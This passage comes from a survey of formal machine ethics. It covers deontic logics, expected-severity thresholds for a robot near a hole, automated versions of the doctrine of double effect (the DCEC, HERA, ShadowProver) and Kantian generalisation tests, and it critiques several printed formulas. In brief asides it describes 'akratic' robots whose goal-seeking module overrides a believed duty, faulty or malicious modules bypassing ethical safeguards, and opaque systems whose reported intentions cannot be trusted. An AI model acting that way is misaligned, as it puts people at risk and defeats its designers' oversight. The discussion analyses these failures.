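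Dominance can't produce this answer. The case has the same structure as the coin bet in which refraining pays €5. Blocking A is best if the miners are in A, blocking B is best if they are in B, and blocking neither is better than blocking the wrong shaft. No choice dominates another, so the rescuers have no knowledge-based duty to choose any of the three. Only conclusive evidence would change this, so even if they are 99% sure that the miners are in A, they have no knowledge-based duty to block it.

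The puzzle can also be stated as an argument whose conclusion looks false. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A. If they are in B, we ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so we ought to block A or we ought to block B. With the objective ought, the argument is sound, but its conclusion is no use to anyone who doesn't know where the miners are. With the doxastic ought, the first two premises are false, because rescuers who don't know where the miners are ought to block neither shaft, even if the miners are in A.

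The rescuers know that blocking neither is objectively forbidden, since one of the other two choices would save everybody. If a designer added a rule that a robot never does what it knows to be objectively forbidden, the rule would remove the best option here and leave only the two gambles.

### Deontic Action Model Logic

The stit logics compare choices that the model already contains, whereas *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) constructs the results of each action from a description of it. Its Deontic Action Model Logic combines the linguist Daniel Lassiter's proposal that "ought" expresses expected moral value with the action model, which logicians use to describe how an event changes what people know.

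A model in this logic has a set of possible worlds, each with a natural number as its desirability value. An action model lists the actions available to one agent at a decision point and the precondition for each. The program pairs every world with every action whose precondition the world satisfies. The agent can tell its own actions apart, so the resulting worlds form a separate group for each action. The expected value of an action is the average desirability of the worlds in its group that the agent considers possible.

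For the miners problem, Cignarale uses six worlds, one for each combination of the shaft the miners are in and the number of lives saved (10, 0 or 9). The precondition for blocking A is "the miners are in A and ten survive, or they are in B and none survives". Two worlds satisfy it, with an average of 5 lives saved. Blocking B also averages 5, and blocking neither averages 9.

The formula O_i(α | φ) means "agent i ought to do α under the condition φ". It is true when φ holds after α and no other action at the same decision point has a higher expected value. Blocking neither shaft is therefore obligatory when φ is a logical truth, which matches people's intuitions.

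The condition φ works differently from the condition in the ranking-based obligation O(φ | ψ), because it is not used to calculate the averages. For example, "if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A" is false in this logic, because blocking A still averages 5 and blocking neither still averages 9. To change the averages, the designer has to add an action that tells the rescuers where the miners are.

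Cignarale illustrates such an action with a variation on the case of the nurse and the allergic patient. Alice, who doesn't know about the allergy, has to choose between two drugs. The usual one almost always works, but never for allergic patients. The other works 40% of the time for everybody. If allergy and no allergy are weighted equally, the usual drug averages 50 and the other 40, so Alice ought to give the usual one. If her colleague Bethany, who knows about the allergy, tells Alice, the average for the usual drug falls to 0, and Alice ought to give the other.

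Cignarale wants to conclude that Bethany ought to tell Alice, but this does not follow from expected value alone. Bethany considers two worlds possible, one where Alice gives the useless drug (value 0) and one where she gives the other drug (value 40). Both remain possible whether or not Bethany speaks, so speaking and staying silent each average 20. The definition makes every action with the highest average obligatory, so Bethany ought to speak and ought to stay silent. Cignarale's formula favours speaking only because he includes in its condition what Alice ought to do when better informed. A more useful model would let Bethany predict that Alice will choose differently once she knows.

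Horty's treatment of ties is safer. When two choices are equally good, he requires only what they have in common, so Bethany would have no duty either way. That is still the wrong answer, but it avoids giving her two incompatible duties.

Cignarale presents a proof that his axioms are sound, but one axiom as printed is not. It states that α is obligatory under the condition ¬φ exactly when the precondition of α holds and α is not obligatory under φ. Let φ be a logical truth. Blocking A is not obligatory under φ, because it is better to block neither. By the axiom, blocking A would then be obligatory under ¬φ, even though ¬φ is a contradiction and can't hold after any action. Adding the missing requirement that α have the highest expected value removes this error.

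Cignarale also assumes that all the worlds an agent considers possible are equally likely, and leaves probabilities to future work. This assumption can badly distort the results. Suppose the drug that is safe for everybody worked 60% of the time. Its average would then exceed the usual drug's 50, so Alice would be obliged to give it to every patient, even if only one in a hundred is allergic and the usual drug would cure almost all the others.

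### The robot at the hole

The same calculation applies to the robot that can't tell whether the human has noticed the hole. Let p be the probability that she has not. Going or waiting has an expected severity of 10p for her, and blocking has a severity of 4. The robot therefore ought to block when 10p > 4, or when the chance of a fall is above 40%.

Rules that sort actions into "believed harmful" and "believed harmless" do not produce such a threshold. If a collision counts as harm, these rules allow the robot either to drive on or to do nothing. Under rules based on expected severity, the robot always has at least one permitted action. This also holds on a slippery floor, where the threshold stays at 40% because a failed attempt to block has the same result as waiting.

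Expected severity also handles many small risks better. If a robot performs 100 actions a day, each with a 1% chance of causing a fall of severity 10, the expected severity for the day is 100 × 0.01 × 10 = 10, even if the risks aren't independent. As long as the values can be added, a set of actions that are each worth their risk is also worth its total risk, so a program won't permit each of two actions but forbid doing both.

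The threshold is only as reliable as the values used to calculate it. If the program adds the robot's own severity of 4 in a collision, the total severity of blocking is 8 and the threshold rises to 80%. If it leaves that out but awards the robot 1 point for reaching its goal, the threshold is 50%. The robot would then fail to block a person who has a 45% chance of falling into a hole, because blocking would keep it from reaching its goal.

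In Cignarale's logic, the threshold also depends on how finely the designer divides the possibilities. Desirability has to be a natural number, so let a safe human count as 10, a collision as 6 and a fall as 0. With two worlds, one where she has noticed and one where she has not, going averages 5 and blocking 6, so the robot ought to block. Now suppose the designer distinguishes two ways of noticing, by seeing the hole and by hearing a warning. With three equally likely worlds, going averages 20/3, or about 6.7, and the robot ought to go. It has learned nothing new about her. (Waiting also averages 6.7, so by the same definition the robot ought to wait as well.)

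Dominance avoids this dependence because it uses no probabilities. But as long as the robot can't rule out either possibility, dominance doesn't require it to block, even if the chance of a fall is 99%.

### One person's harm against another's

The more serious objection to this approach is that valuing outcomes by adding up severities lets enough small harms to some people outweigh a grave harm to someone else. Three collisions count as worse than one fall, so a robot that can prevent either the collisions or the fall, but not both, ought to let the person fall. It also ought to push a person into the hole if that is the only way to prevent three collisions.

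The hospital case of Bringsjord and colleagues, with one patient on life support and five people waiting for organs, has the same structure. If the value of a history is the number of survivors, ending the life support is the better choice when each recipient has more than a 20% chance of being saved, because more than one of the five is then expected to survive. Choosing by expected value thus leads to the harsh code that the researchers wanted to exclude.

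Defenders can reply that the logic does not require adding up benefits and harms. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen follow Horty in leaving the meaning of value open, so it may be a total, an average, or a measure that depends on how benefits and harms are distributed. The designer could therefore have the program compare outcomes by the most serious harm first and use less serious harms only to break ties. If falls rank as more serious than collisions, no number of collisions can outweigh a fall. The consequence engine of Dennis and colleagues similarly considers harm to humans before harm to the robot.

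Priorities work well when the outcome of each action is certain, but ties become rare when outcomes are uncertain. Going risks a fall unless the robot is certain that the human has noticed the hole. If falls have absolute priority, the threshold for blocking drops from 40% to 0%, and the robot collides with everyone who comes near the hole. Huemer raised the same kind of problem for absolute bans.

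The program could treat small differences in risk as ties, but then it may find no best action at all. Suppose it ignores differences below 1% and has three options:

| Option | Chance of a fall | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 3 |
| Y | 0.8% | 2 |
| Z | 1.6% | 1 |

Y is better than X because their fall risks count as tied and Y causes fewer collisions. Z is better than Y for the same reason. But X is better than Z because their fall risks differ by 1.6%, which is too much to ignore, so whichever option the robot chooses, another is better.

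Another kind of priority is based on people instead of harms. The program compares the worst-off person under each option, then the second worst-off, and so on. One fall is then worse than any number of collisions, because a fall has a severity of 10 and a collision has a severity of 4. Under uncertainty, the program must compare either each person's expected harm or the possible outcomes themselves. If it compares expected harm, it would expose 100 people to a 1% chance of a fall each (an expected severity of 0.1 per person) to spare one person a collision, even though on average one of the 100 would fall. If it compares outcomes, it needs a way to weigh a small chance of a bad outcome against a large chance of a milder one, which requires the numbers that the priorities were meant to replace.

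Neither kind of priority stops the robot from pushing one person into the hole to prevent two others from falling. The most serious harm is a fall whether or not the robot pushes, and one fall is better than two. The worst-off person also falls either way, and the second-worst-off is better off if the robot pushes.

To rule this out, the designer could give priority to avoiding harm that the robot itself brings about. The stit operator alone cannot identify that harm, because it does not distinguish acts from omissions. The values would have to depend on how each harm comes about, as well as on how bad it is and who suffers it.

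## Intention, side effects and the doctrine of double effect

A robot that only adds up harms would push one person into a hole to keep two others from falling in. Many people would condemn this but accept steering a runaway trolley away from two people and towards one. The doctrine of double effect, a long-established principle in ethics and law, explains the difference. It permits an action that does both good and harm if the good is large enough and the harm is only a side effect, which the agent neither intends nor uses as a means to the good.

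Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu have formalised the doctrine in their deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic that combines obligation with belief, intention and events in time. Their 2017 paper, *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, cites a study by Hauser and colleagues in which many people, whatever their background, made choices that fit the doctrine. It also cites an experiment by Malle and colleagues, who found that people judge robots and humans differently in such cases, so their judgments of robots may not fit the doctrine.

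### The deontic cognitive event calculus

The calculus builds on the event calculus, a logical language for describing how events change the world. A fluent is a fact that can begin or cease to be true, such as "the human is walking towards the hole". Events initiate and terminate fluents at particular moments.

Every expression belongs to a sort, which works like a type in a programming language. The main sorts are agents, moments, fluents, events and action types. Blocking is an action type, and combining it with robot r gives an action, written action(r, block), which is a kind of event. The sorts prevent a designer from writing nonsensical statements such as "a moment blocks a human".

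Four of the calculus's operators matter most here:

- B(r, t, φ): at time t, r believes that φ. This is B_r φ with a time added.
- K(r, t, φ): at time t, r knows that φ.
- I(r, t, φ): at time t, r intends that φ.
- O(r, t, ψ, φ): at time t, if ψ is the case, r ought to see to it that φ.

A full formula for the robot at the hole is

B(r, t, O(r, t, Holds(*walking*, t), happens(action(r, block), t′)))

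The formula means that robot r believes at time t that, if the human is walking towards the hole at t, r ought to see to it that it blocks her at t′. The belief and the action have separate times, so the robot can believe now that it ought to block her in two seconds.

The calculus defines its operators by inference rules alone, without possible worlds, and some of these rules are hard to reconcile with fallible sensors. One rule is that an agent knows whatever it perceives. Since knowledge implies truth, a camera report can count as perception only if it is correct. The rule for communication is weaker. If a speaker tells a hearer that φ, the hearer believes that the speaker believes φ. A designer could therefore handle a fallible camera by treating it as a speaker.

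Beliefs also never lapse. If the robot believes at noon that someone is behind the door at noon, it believes this at all later times. If a second look shows that the "person" was a coat on a hook, the robot has contradictory beliefs about noon and can infer anything from them, including a duty to push the door. The designer has to remove outdated beliefs by some means outside these rules.

### From duty to intention

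A robot that believes it has a duty still needs a reason to act on it. The calculus has a rule for this, which appears in full in a set of lecture slides, Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*. Here χ stands for "a performs a certain action at a certain time":

1. B(a, t, φ)
2. B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ))
3. O(a, t, φ, χ)
4. Therefore K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)).

In words, if an agent believes φ, believes that φ gives it a duty to act, and really has that duty, then it knows that it intends to act, and therefore does intend to. (The original marks some occurrences of a with a star, which means that the agent is thinking of itself as itself. Robot 7 could believe that robot 7 ought to block without realising that it is robot 7.)

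The agent can form an intention even when it is wrong about φ. If the robot mistakenly believes that the human is walking towards the hole, it still intends to block her, as a designer would want. But it can't be wrong about the duty, because line 3 requires the duty to be real. This requirement gives little protection in practice, because the program can use line 3 only if a designer has entered the duty as a fact, and a designer who gives the robot a mistaken belief about its duties may well enter the same mistake there.

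*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) uses a simpler rule for a smaller version of the calculus. The rule omits line 3 and concludes that the agent has χ as a goal, so the agent only needs to believe it has the duty. Neither rule sets priorities. A robot that believes it ought to save Ann and ought to save Bob forms both intentions or both goals, depending on the rule, even if it can save only one of them.

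### Akratic robots

People sometimes fail to do what they believe they ought to do, which philosophers call akrasia. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014) give the example of a man who knows he ought not to drink himself unconscious, sincerely wants not to, and does so anyway. They hold that robots are immune to human vices such as lust and sloth, but that a badly engineered robot could have a purely intellectual form of akrasia.

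Their definition has eight conditions, which we can apply to the hole example. The robot believes that it ought to block, and it desires to go to its goal. Going rules out blocking, and the robot knows this. Its desire overrides its belief, so it goes, and it goes because of the desire. Later it believes that it ought to have blocked.

The calculus rules this out if the duty is real and the robot believes that its condition holds. The robot then intends to block. By another rule, an agent that intends an action perceives itself performing it, and since perception implies truth, the robot does block. As printed, this rule places the action at the moment of the intention, so it makes sense only for immediate actions. The rules thus describe a robot that already does what it intends, which a programmer still has to build. The proof in Bringsjord's 2006 hospital case relied on a similar assumption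 of compliance.

The 2014 study models a robot as a fixed substrate, comparable to an operating system, with removable modules that each have their own knowledge base. This suggests that akrasia could arise in a real machine when a navigation module with the goal of reaching a charging point sends commands to the motors while the duty to block goes unused in another module. The researchers demonstrated akrasia with two real robots that were tempted to violate the principles of just war. The group later proposed putting the ethical rules into the operating system and requiring all other code to comply with them, because a faulty or malicious module could bypass safeguards placed at a higher level.

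### The clauses of the doctrine

For their version of the doctrine, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that a function μ gives each fluent a value at each moment, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. An action complies with the doctrine if it satisfies every clause in the table.

| Clause | Condition | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The action is not forbidden in this situation. | duties |
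| F2 | The good outweighs the harm by more than a fixed amount γ. | values |
| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect, which satisfies F2 even without the other good effects. | intentions |
| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect. | intentions |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good effect. | causes |

For F2, the program adds up the values of the fluents that the action initiates and subtracts the values of those it terminates, at every moment up to a horizon H:

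Σ (from y = t + 1 to H) [Σ μ(initiated fluents, y) − Σ μ(terminated fluents, y)] > γ

For F4, the program must determine whether a harm is a means to a good effect. It deletes every formula that mentions any person or object involved in the harm. If the good effect then no longer occurs, the harm was a means.

Two of the printed formulas need correcting before use. F1 has an extra negation, so an action passes even if the program can prove it is forbidden. The definition of a "means" deletes the formulas it should keep. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear in both cases.

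The informal version also requires that, if there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave this condition out of the formal version because it involves reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to automate.

None of the clauses in the 2017 version of the doctrine contains the belief operator, although the robot's beliefs can affect its intentions. Govindarajulu and colleagues restate the doctrine so that the agent only has to believe that the action is not forbidden and that the good outweighs the harm. Like other belief-relative duties, this version excuses a robot that never checked whether its beliefs were true.

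### Two trolley cases

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their clauses on two well-known cases. In both, a trolley is heading for two people who can't get out of the way. In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing the third person in front of it, which kills him.

| Clause | Switching | Pushing |
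|---|---|---|
| F1: not forbidden | passes | passes |
| F2: enough good | passes | passes |
| F3a: good effect intended | passes | passes |
| F3b: no bad effect intended | passes | passes |
| F4: harm not a means | passes | fails |

The researchers gave the agent a duty to save the two people because participants in the human experiments receive the same instruction. The agent knows its situation and believes it has this duty, so the rule from duty to intention makes it intend to save them, which satisfies F3a. Nothing in the program produces an intention to kill the third person, so F3b also holds.

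To check F4, the program removes the third person from the scenario and tests whether the other two still survive. If the agent switches the trolley, they do, so the third person's death is a side effect. In the scenario where the agent pushes him, removing him leaves nobody to stop the trolley and it kills the other two, so the program classifies his death as a means.

Each case needed fewer than 40 formulas. In the switching case, simulating the events took 0.59 seconds without the switch and 1.12 seconds with it. In the pushing case, it took 0.60 seconds without the push and 0.80 seconds with it. The theorem prover ShadowProver took 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together. Checking F4 took 0.49 seconds for switching and 0.055 seconds for pushing. The average total was about 2.1 seconds per case, enough time for a pedestrian to walk about three metres.

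### Why one death can outweigh another

In the simulation, each dead person has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and γ is 0.5. Suppose the trolley moves one position per moment and the horizon is 10. If the robot does nothing, the trolley kills one person at moment 4 and another at moment 5. They are dead for 7 and 6 moments, which gives a total of −13. Switching kills the third person at moment 6, which gives a total of −5. The net benefit of switching is therefore 8, well above γ.

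The printed version of F2 does not give this result. If the agent switches, the two deaths never happen, so the action doesn't terminate them, and the formula counts only the third person's death. The sensible calculation compares a run with the action to a run without it, and the researchers simulated both.

Even with the corrected calculation, the program would absurdly permit an agent to kill one person to save another just because the victim dies two moments later than the other would have. Suppose only one person is on the main track, at the position the trolley reaches at moment 4. Doing nothing scores −7 and switching scores −5, so switching has a net benefit of 2, which is again above γ, and it also satisfies the other clauses. Counting each death once would avoid this result, because the net benefit would be 0.

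### Triple effect

Some philosophers think the doctrine forbids too much. Suppose the side track loops back to the main track, so that the trolley would still kill the two people if it did not hit the third person first. They can be saved only if he is there, yet many people still think switching is permissible. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect allows such an action as long as the agent doesn't intend the harm, even if the harm is causally necessary for the good effect.

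Govindarajulu and Bringsjord regard triple effect as covered by their version of double effect. The natural way to obtain it, dropping F4 and keeping F3b, would make the program permit pushing as well as switching, because the two cases in their simulation differ only in F4. F3b doesn't exclude pushing because the calculus has no rule that leads from intending an end to intending the means. The only printed rule that produces intentions starts from a duty, so the robot can intend harm only if the designer gives it that intention directly or gives it a duty to do harm. RAIR Lab (2022), the group's publication list, includes a separate 2018 paper on automating triple effect.

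### HERA and causal models

HERA, a software library for robots, checks actions against the doctrine without proving theorems in a modal logic. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel represent a situation with true-or-false variables, equations for how these depend on one another, a value for each action and consequence, and a list of what the agent intends by each action. The equations can't be circular, so the program can always calculate what an action leads to.

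HERA permits an action under the doctrine if it satisfies five conditions:

1. The action itself is not bad.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The values of the action's direct consequences add up to more than zero.

To test condition 4, the program sets the harm to false and leaves the action unchanged. If the good consequence then does not occur, the harm was a means to it. The table shows the results for three dilemmas.

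| Action | Harm | If the harm is set to false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| switch a trolley away from five people | One other person dies. | The five still survive. | permitted |
| throw the heaviest passenger off a sinking boat | He drowns. | The other three still survive. | permitted |
| tell Mr Smith that his care robot will go to the junkyard unless he exercises | He believes something false. | He doesn't exercise, so his health doesn't improve. | forbidden |

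In the trolley case, one person's death has a value of −1 and the survival of the other five has a value of 5, for a total of 4. In the boat case, the heaviest passenger would drown anyway if the boat sank, so HERA does not count his death as caused by throwing him overboard. A designer who finds this too permissive would need a different definition of cause, because the same reasoning excuses killing anyone who is about to die.

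The care robot's list of intentions contains the lie and Mr Smith's health, but not his false belief. The lie therefore passes condition 2, although the plan works only if he believes it. As in the trolley simulation, the condition about means rules out the action, though the condition about intentions might be expected to do so.

HERA's verdict also depends on which equations the designer writes. Suppose we add the case of pushing a man in front of the trolley, with *push* for the action, *dies* for his death and *five* for the death of the five people:

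- With *five* = ¬*push*, setting *dies* to false leaves the five alive, so HERA permits the push.
- With *five* = ¬*dies*, setting *dies* to false kills the five, so HERA forbids it.

The man's body stops the trolley whether or not he dies, which supports the first equation, but most people's moral judgement supports the second. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoid this choice by removing the person instead of the harm.

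The doctrine can also give the wrong answer when the same person suffers the harm and receives the benefit. If the collision keeps the human out of the hole, setting it to false makes her fall, so HERA forbids the robot to block her. Yet most people would rather be bumped than fall into a hole. Removing the person, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do, doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes her danger. They concede that their definition becomes unintuitive when two effects involve the same object. A later version, meant for self-sacrifice, lets an agent use harm as a means if it knows that only it will suffer. A robot near people would need a similar exception for minor harm to the person it is rescuing.

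Lindner and colleagues' HERA can apply a utilitarian principle as well as the doctrine. The utilitarian principle permits only the actions with the highest total value, so it requires the robot to lie to Mr Smith. If the principles conflict, the robot can hesitate or ask a human. This is useful because the doctrine places little constraint on inaction. In these models, refraining has no direct consequences, so a robot that stands by while five people die doesn't violate the doctrine.

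*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) applies ethical principles to whole plans instead of single actions. Its principles include utilitarianism, a ban on actions that are bad in themselves, and a do-no-harm principle, but not double effect. In the trolley case, the do-no-harm principle forbids pulling the lever and permits doing nothing. The principle covers only harms that remain at the end of the plan, so a robot could injure someone and then treat the injury without violating it.

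### The cost of proof

Proofs in a logic this expressive take a lot of computation. Even ordinary first-order logic, which has quantifiers such as "every" and "some" but no modal operators, is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from its premises. HERA avoids this problem by using a finite number of true-or-false variables, but as a result it can't express general statements about all agents or one agent's beliefs about another's.

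A fast prover for ordinary logic can't simply treat belief and knowledge as ordinary predicates. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but doesn't know that the killer is Moe. An ordinary prover would replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows that the killer is Moe, which is a contradiction.

ShadowProver prevents this by a method called shadowing. It replaces each modal formula with a single symbol, so the ordinary prover can't substitute anything inside it. If the ordinary prover fails, ShadowProver applies the modal rules to the original formulas and tries again. For example, suppose it has to prove that the robot has the goal of blocking, using the simpler rule of 2019:

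1. The premises are that the robot believes the human is walking towards the hole and believes that it ought to block if she is. ShadowProver replaces them with p and q, and the desired conclusion with s.
2. The ordinary prover can't derive s from p and q.
3. ShadowProver applies the rule from believed duty to goal, which adds the robot's goal of blocking to the premises.
4. The ordinary prover now has s as a premise, so the proof succeeds.

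Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that efficiency will become a problem. They propose reusing a library of common proof patterns, and note that researchers in software verification and formal physics routinely handle the same difficulty. This reply is reasonable for F4, which requires the program to find a proof, but F1 and F3b require that there be no proof that the action is forbidden or that the agent intends harm. If the prover runs out of time, a program may treat its failure to find a proof as evidence that none exists, and permit a forbidden action. Faster proofs make this error less likely but can't rule it out. As of 2019, the researchers had also not proved that the prover's method is complete, meaning that it finds every proof that exists.

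A safer design would allow an action only after proving that it is permissible and that the robot intends no harm, so a timeout would block the action. However, the printed rules can't prove that an agent lacks an intention, so the robot's program would have to supply that information.

### What a robot intends

It is not obvious what it means for a machine to intend something. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate why intention matters with two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a human or a dog. The cars have the same values and options, and both hit the dog. But one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other complies with the doctrine.

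The researchers require a system to reveal its intentions and prohibitions because they consider a black box, which shows only its inputs and outputs, impossible to verify. Asking such a system what it intends would mean relying on its honesty. When a planning program receives an explicit goal, they treat that goal as its intention.

They also suggest a different definition for such planners, under which one effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of an action that comes earlier in the plan than the action producing the other effect. A plan therefore needs at least two actions for any effect to be a means. If the plan consists only of pushing the man in front of the trolley, none of its effects can be a means, so the clause meant to exclude the push allows it.

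The researchers argue that a separate record of intentions is necessary because a program can't derive them from the system's values alone. Most people would value winning a million dollars, but they don't intend to win it because they know they probably can't. An intention therefore depends at least on value and on the perceived chance of success. The researchers consider it an open question how these combine to produce an intention.

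*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) accepts that intentions are straightforward to determine in belief-desire-intention agents, and proposes a measure called the intention quotient for assessing agents without explicit goals. It argues that manufacturers whose agents cause harm intentionally should meet a higher standard than those whose agents cause it negligently or by accident.

Intentions seem more useful for judging manufacturers and systems than for filtering a robot's actions. If a filter stopped the dog-hating car from hitting the dog, its only other option would be to hit the human. The car's intention is a good reason to take it off the road, but not to make it choose the worse action.

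### Uncertain values and conflicting reports

The 2017 version of the doctrine cannot handle uncertainty. HERA can handle uncertainty about values by assigning probabilities to several causal models. Lindner and colleagues use a deliberately absurd example, in which a robot doesn't know whether baking a cake is good or bad, or whether killing three people is good or bad. The robot starts with four equally likely models, one for each combination of values. It assumes that people praise good things and condemn bad things with a probability of 80%.

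After the robot sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing, the probability that killing is permissible under the doctrine falls from 50% to 20%. Each further condemnation divides the odds by four, so the probability falls below 1% only after four condemnations in total. A designer should not leave a robot to learn this from scratch.

Robots can also have conflicting information about facts. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes a military squad that has to decide whether to destroy a former hospital. Terrorists may be using it to plan an attack, but there may also be civilians inside. Two low-altitude drones, one of them faulty, a high-altitude drone and a radar that can see through walls send conflicting reports to a program called the adjudicator. The conflict affects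 only the doctrine's clause that the good must outweigh the harm.

The adjudicator treats the devices as agents with beliefs, and grades each claim according to how many of them support it:

1. At least one other agent believes the claim.
2. Believing the claim is more reasonable than withholding judgement.
3. Believing the claim is more reasonable than believing its negation.
4. Every agent believes the claim.

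The researchers explain that, other things being equal, the more reasonable of two claims is the one that more agents believe. But their formal definition requires only that, for every agent that supports the less reasonable claim, some agent supports the more reasonable one. The same agent can count each time, so one faulty drone that reports no civilians ties with any number of devices that report some. Counting the agents would fix this but would still give too much weight to several drones that share the same defect.

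## Duties stated as limits on what an agent can rationally believe

In the systems described so far, a designer has to supply either the duties or the values from which a program computes them. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), instead derive duties from the requirement that an agent's reasons be consistent, an idea from Immanuel Kant. They use no obligation operator. They call a rule unethical if it fails any of their tests, which concern what an agent can or must rationally believe about the rule.

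Hooker and Kim developed this approach in response to a healthcare system by Anderson and Anderson that learns from ethicists' judgements how to weigh duties against each other. In Hooker and Kim's reconstruction of one case, violating a patient's autonomy scores −2 and a small benefit to the patient scores +1. They then imagine a company that gives false evidence against an innocent manager to raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders gain, the violation has to score about −10,001 to outweigh the benefits, although the company wrongs the manager just as much as if only one shareholder gained.

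### Action plans

An action plan has the form

C(a) ⇒_a A(a)

which means that agent a takes the reasons C as sufficient for doing A. The arrow does not stand for logical implication. It represents what a regards as a justification, whether or not anyone else would find it convincing.

The reasons given for a plan must be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. Suppose an ambulance driver with no patient on board uses his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. If he would also use it when late to collect his children, his real reason is that he needs to be on time. This requirement prevents an agent from getting a bad plan through the tests by describing it too narrowly.

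Hooker and Kim do not consider machines autonomous enough to have duties. In their account, the agent a is the human programmer, and the tests determine which rules the programmer may put into a machine.

### Rational constraint and ordinary belief

R_a φ, which Hooker and Kim write with a box, means that agent a cannot rationally deny φ. Its dual, ¬R_a ¬φ, means that a can rationally believe φ.

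The ordinary belief operator describes what an agent believes, whereas R_a describes what rationality requires. R_a φ can be true even if a has never thought about φ. For example, a programmer who never considered whether a robot's arm could break someone's wrist still can't rationally deny that it could. But R_a φ does not imply φ, because good evidence can be misleading.

This prevents an agent from escaping a duty by not forming the belief that triggers it. How much that helps depends on what counts as evidence. In a later position paper in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (edited by Nerode and Liu, 2024), Hooker ties rational belief to the "available evidence". If that means only the evidence an agent already has, the agent can still escape a duty by not looking for more.

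### The generalisation principle

If certain reasons justify my action, they justify the same action for anyone else who has them. Hooker and Kim conclude that my reasons must still hold when everyone who has them acts on them. With Poss(φ) for "φ is physically possible", an action plan passes the test only if

¬R_a ¬Poss(∀x(C(x) ⇒_x A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

In words, a can rationally believe it possible that everyone adopts the plan while a's own reasons still apply and a acts on them.

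The main example is a customer who steals a watch from an open display because he would like to have it and can get away with stealing it.

1. Suppose everyone with these two reasons steals.
2. Shops respond by locking up their watches and installing security systems.
3. The customer can then no longer get away with stealing, so his second reason is false.
4. He therefore can't rationally believe that his plan would still work if everyone adopted it, and the plan is unethical.

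The ambulance driver's plan fails in the same way, because the city would crack down if every driver in a hurry used the siren. The narrower plan about meetings with the boss would pass, since such meetings are too rare for anyone to notice the abuse. Plans therefore have to be stated in general terms.

The principle is less useful against violence. If every robot shoved aside anyone who stood between it and its charger, each robot would still reach its charger, so the principle would not rule out the shoving.

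### The joint autonomy principle

Hooker and Kim therefore add a principle that protects other people's action plans. Suppose b has the plan D(b) ⇒_b E(b). Agent a's plan violates b's autonomy when

R_a Poss(C(a) ∧ D(b)) ∧ R_a(A(a) ↪ ¬E(b))

where ↪ means "interferes with". In words, a can't rationally deny that both sets of reasons could apply together, or that doing A would interfere with b's doing E.

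The principle covers bodily injury without a separate definition of harm, because a badly injured or dead person can't carry out most of their plans. It is called "joint" because it also applies to groups. Someone who throws a bomb into a crowd may have no reason to believe that it will hurt any particular person, but can't rationally deny that it will stop some of them from carrying out their plans.

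The principle protects only coherent, ethical plans, so stopping a bicycle thief does not violate the thief's autonomy. It also does not protect people who have no plan. A robot would not violate a sleepwalker's autonomy by blocking her path, or even by causing her pain without disrupting any plan she had.

Because plans are conditional, some kinds of coercion don't violate autonomy. Suppose a pedestrian plans to cross the street to a bus stop if no cars are coming. Someone who pulls her back when the street is clear violates her autonomy, but someone who pulls her out of the path of a car she hasn't seen does not. His reason for pulling her back is that a car is coming, and her reason for crossing includes that no car is coming, so both reasons can't apply at once.

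This result depends on how we describe her reasons. If her reason is that she *sees* no car, that reason can be true even when a car is coming, so the rescue violates her autonomy. Hooker and Kim's description is more plausible, since people look at the road to find out whether it is clear.

They treat informed consent similarly. If a patient has agreed that staff may restrict her privileges when she misses her medication, any rational plan she has to use those privileges includes the condition that she took it. The staff plan to restrict them because she didn't take it, so the two plans never conflict. The consent counts only if she understood the consequences and had a realistic alternative.

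McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, argues that the autonomy principle is too restrictive. If two guests both want the last slice of brie, the one who gets there first does nothing wrong by taking it, although he frustrates the other's plan. Hooker and Kim could reply that each guest plans to take the slice only if nobody else gets there first, so their reasons can't both apply.

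McDonald also thinks that a Kantian machine ethics should give more weight to the rule against treating people merely as means. This criticism is harder to answer, because a robot that secretly filmed someone to entertain its owner might use her merely as a means without interfering with any of her plans.

### The robot at the hole

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) replaces interference with a test of whether two plans are consistent:

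¬R_a ¬Poss(A(a) ∧ E(b)) ∨ ¬R_a Poss(C(a) ∧ D(b))

Two plans pass if agent a can rationally believe that both actions are possible together, or that the reasons for them can't both apply. The table applies this test to the human at the hole, assuming the programmer knows which case the robot is in and that a collision would not injure the human.

| Situation | Robot blocks | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
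| She has not seen the hole and will fall in. | Consistent: she walks on because she thinks the ground is safe, and it isn't. | Inconsistent: the fall prevents her from carrying out her later plans. |
| She has seen the hole and plans to step over it. | Inconsistent: her reasons still apply, and the robot stops her. | Consistent |

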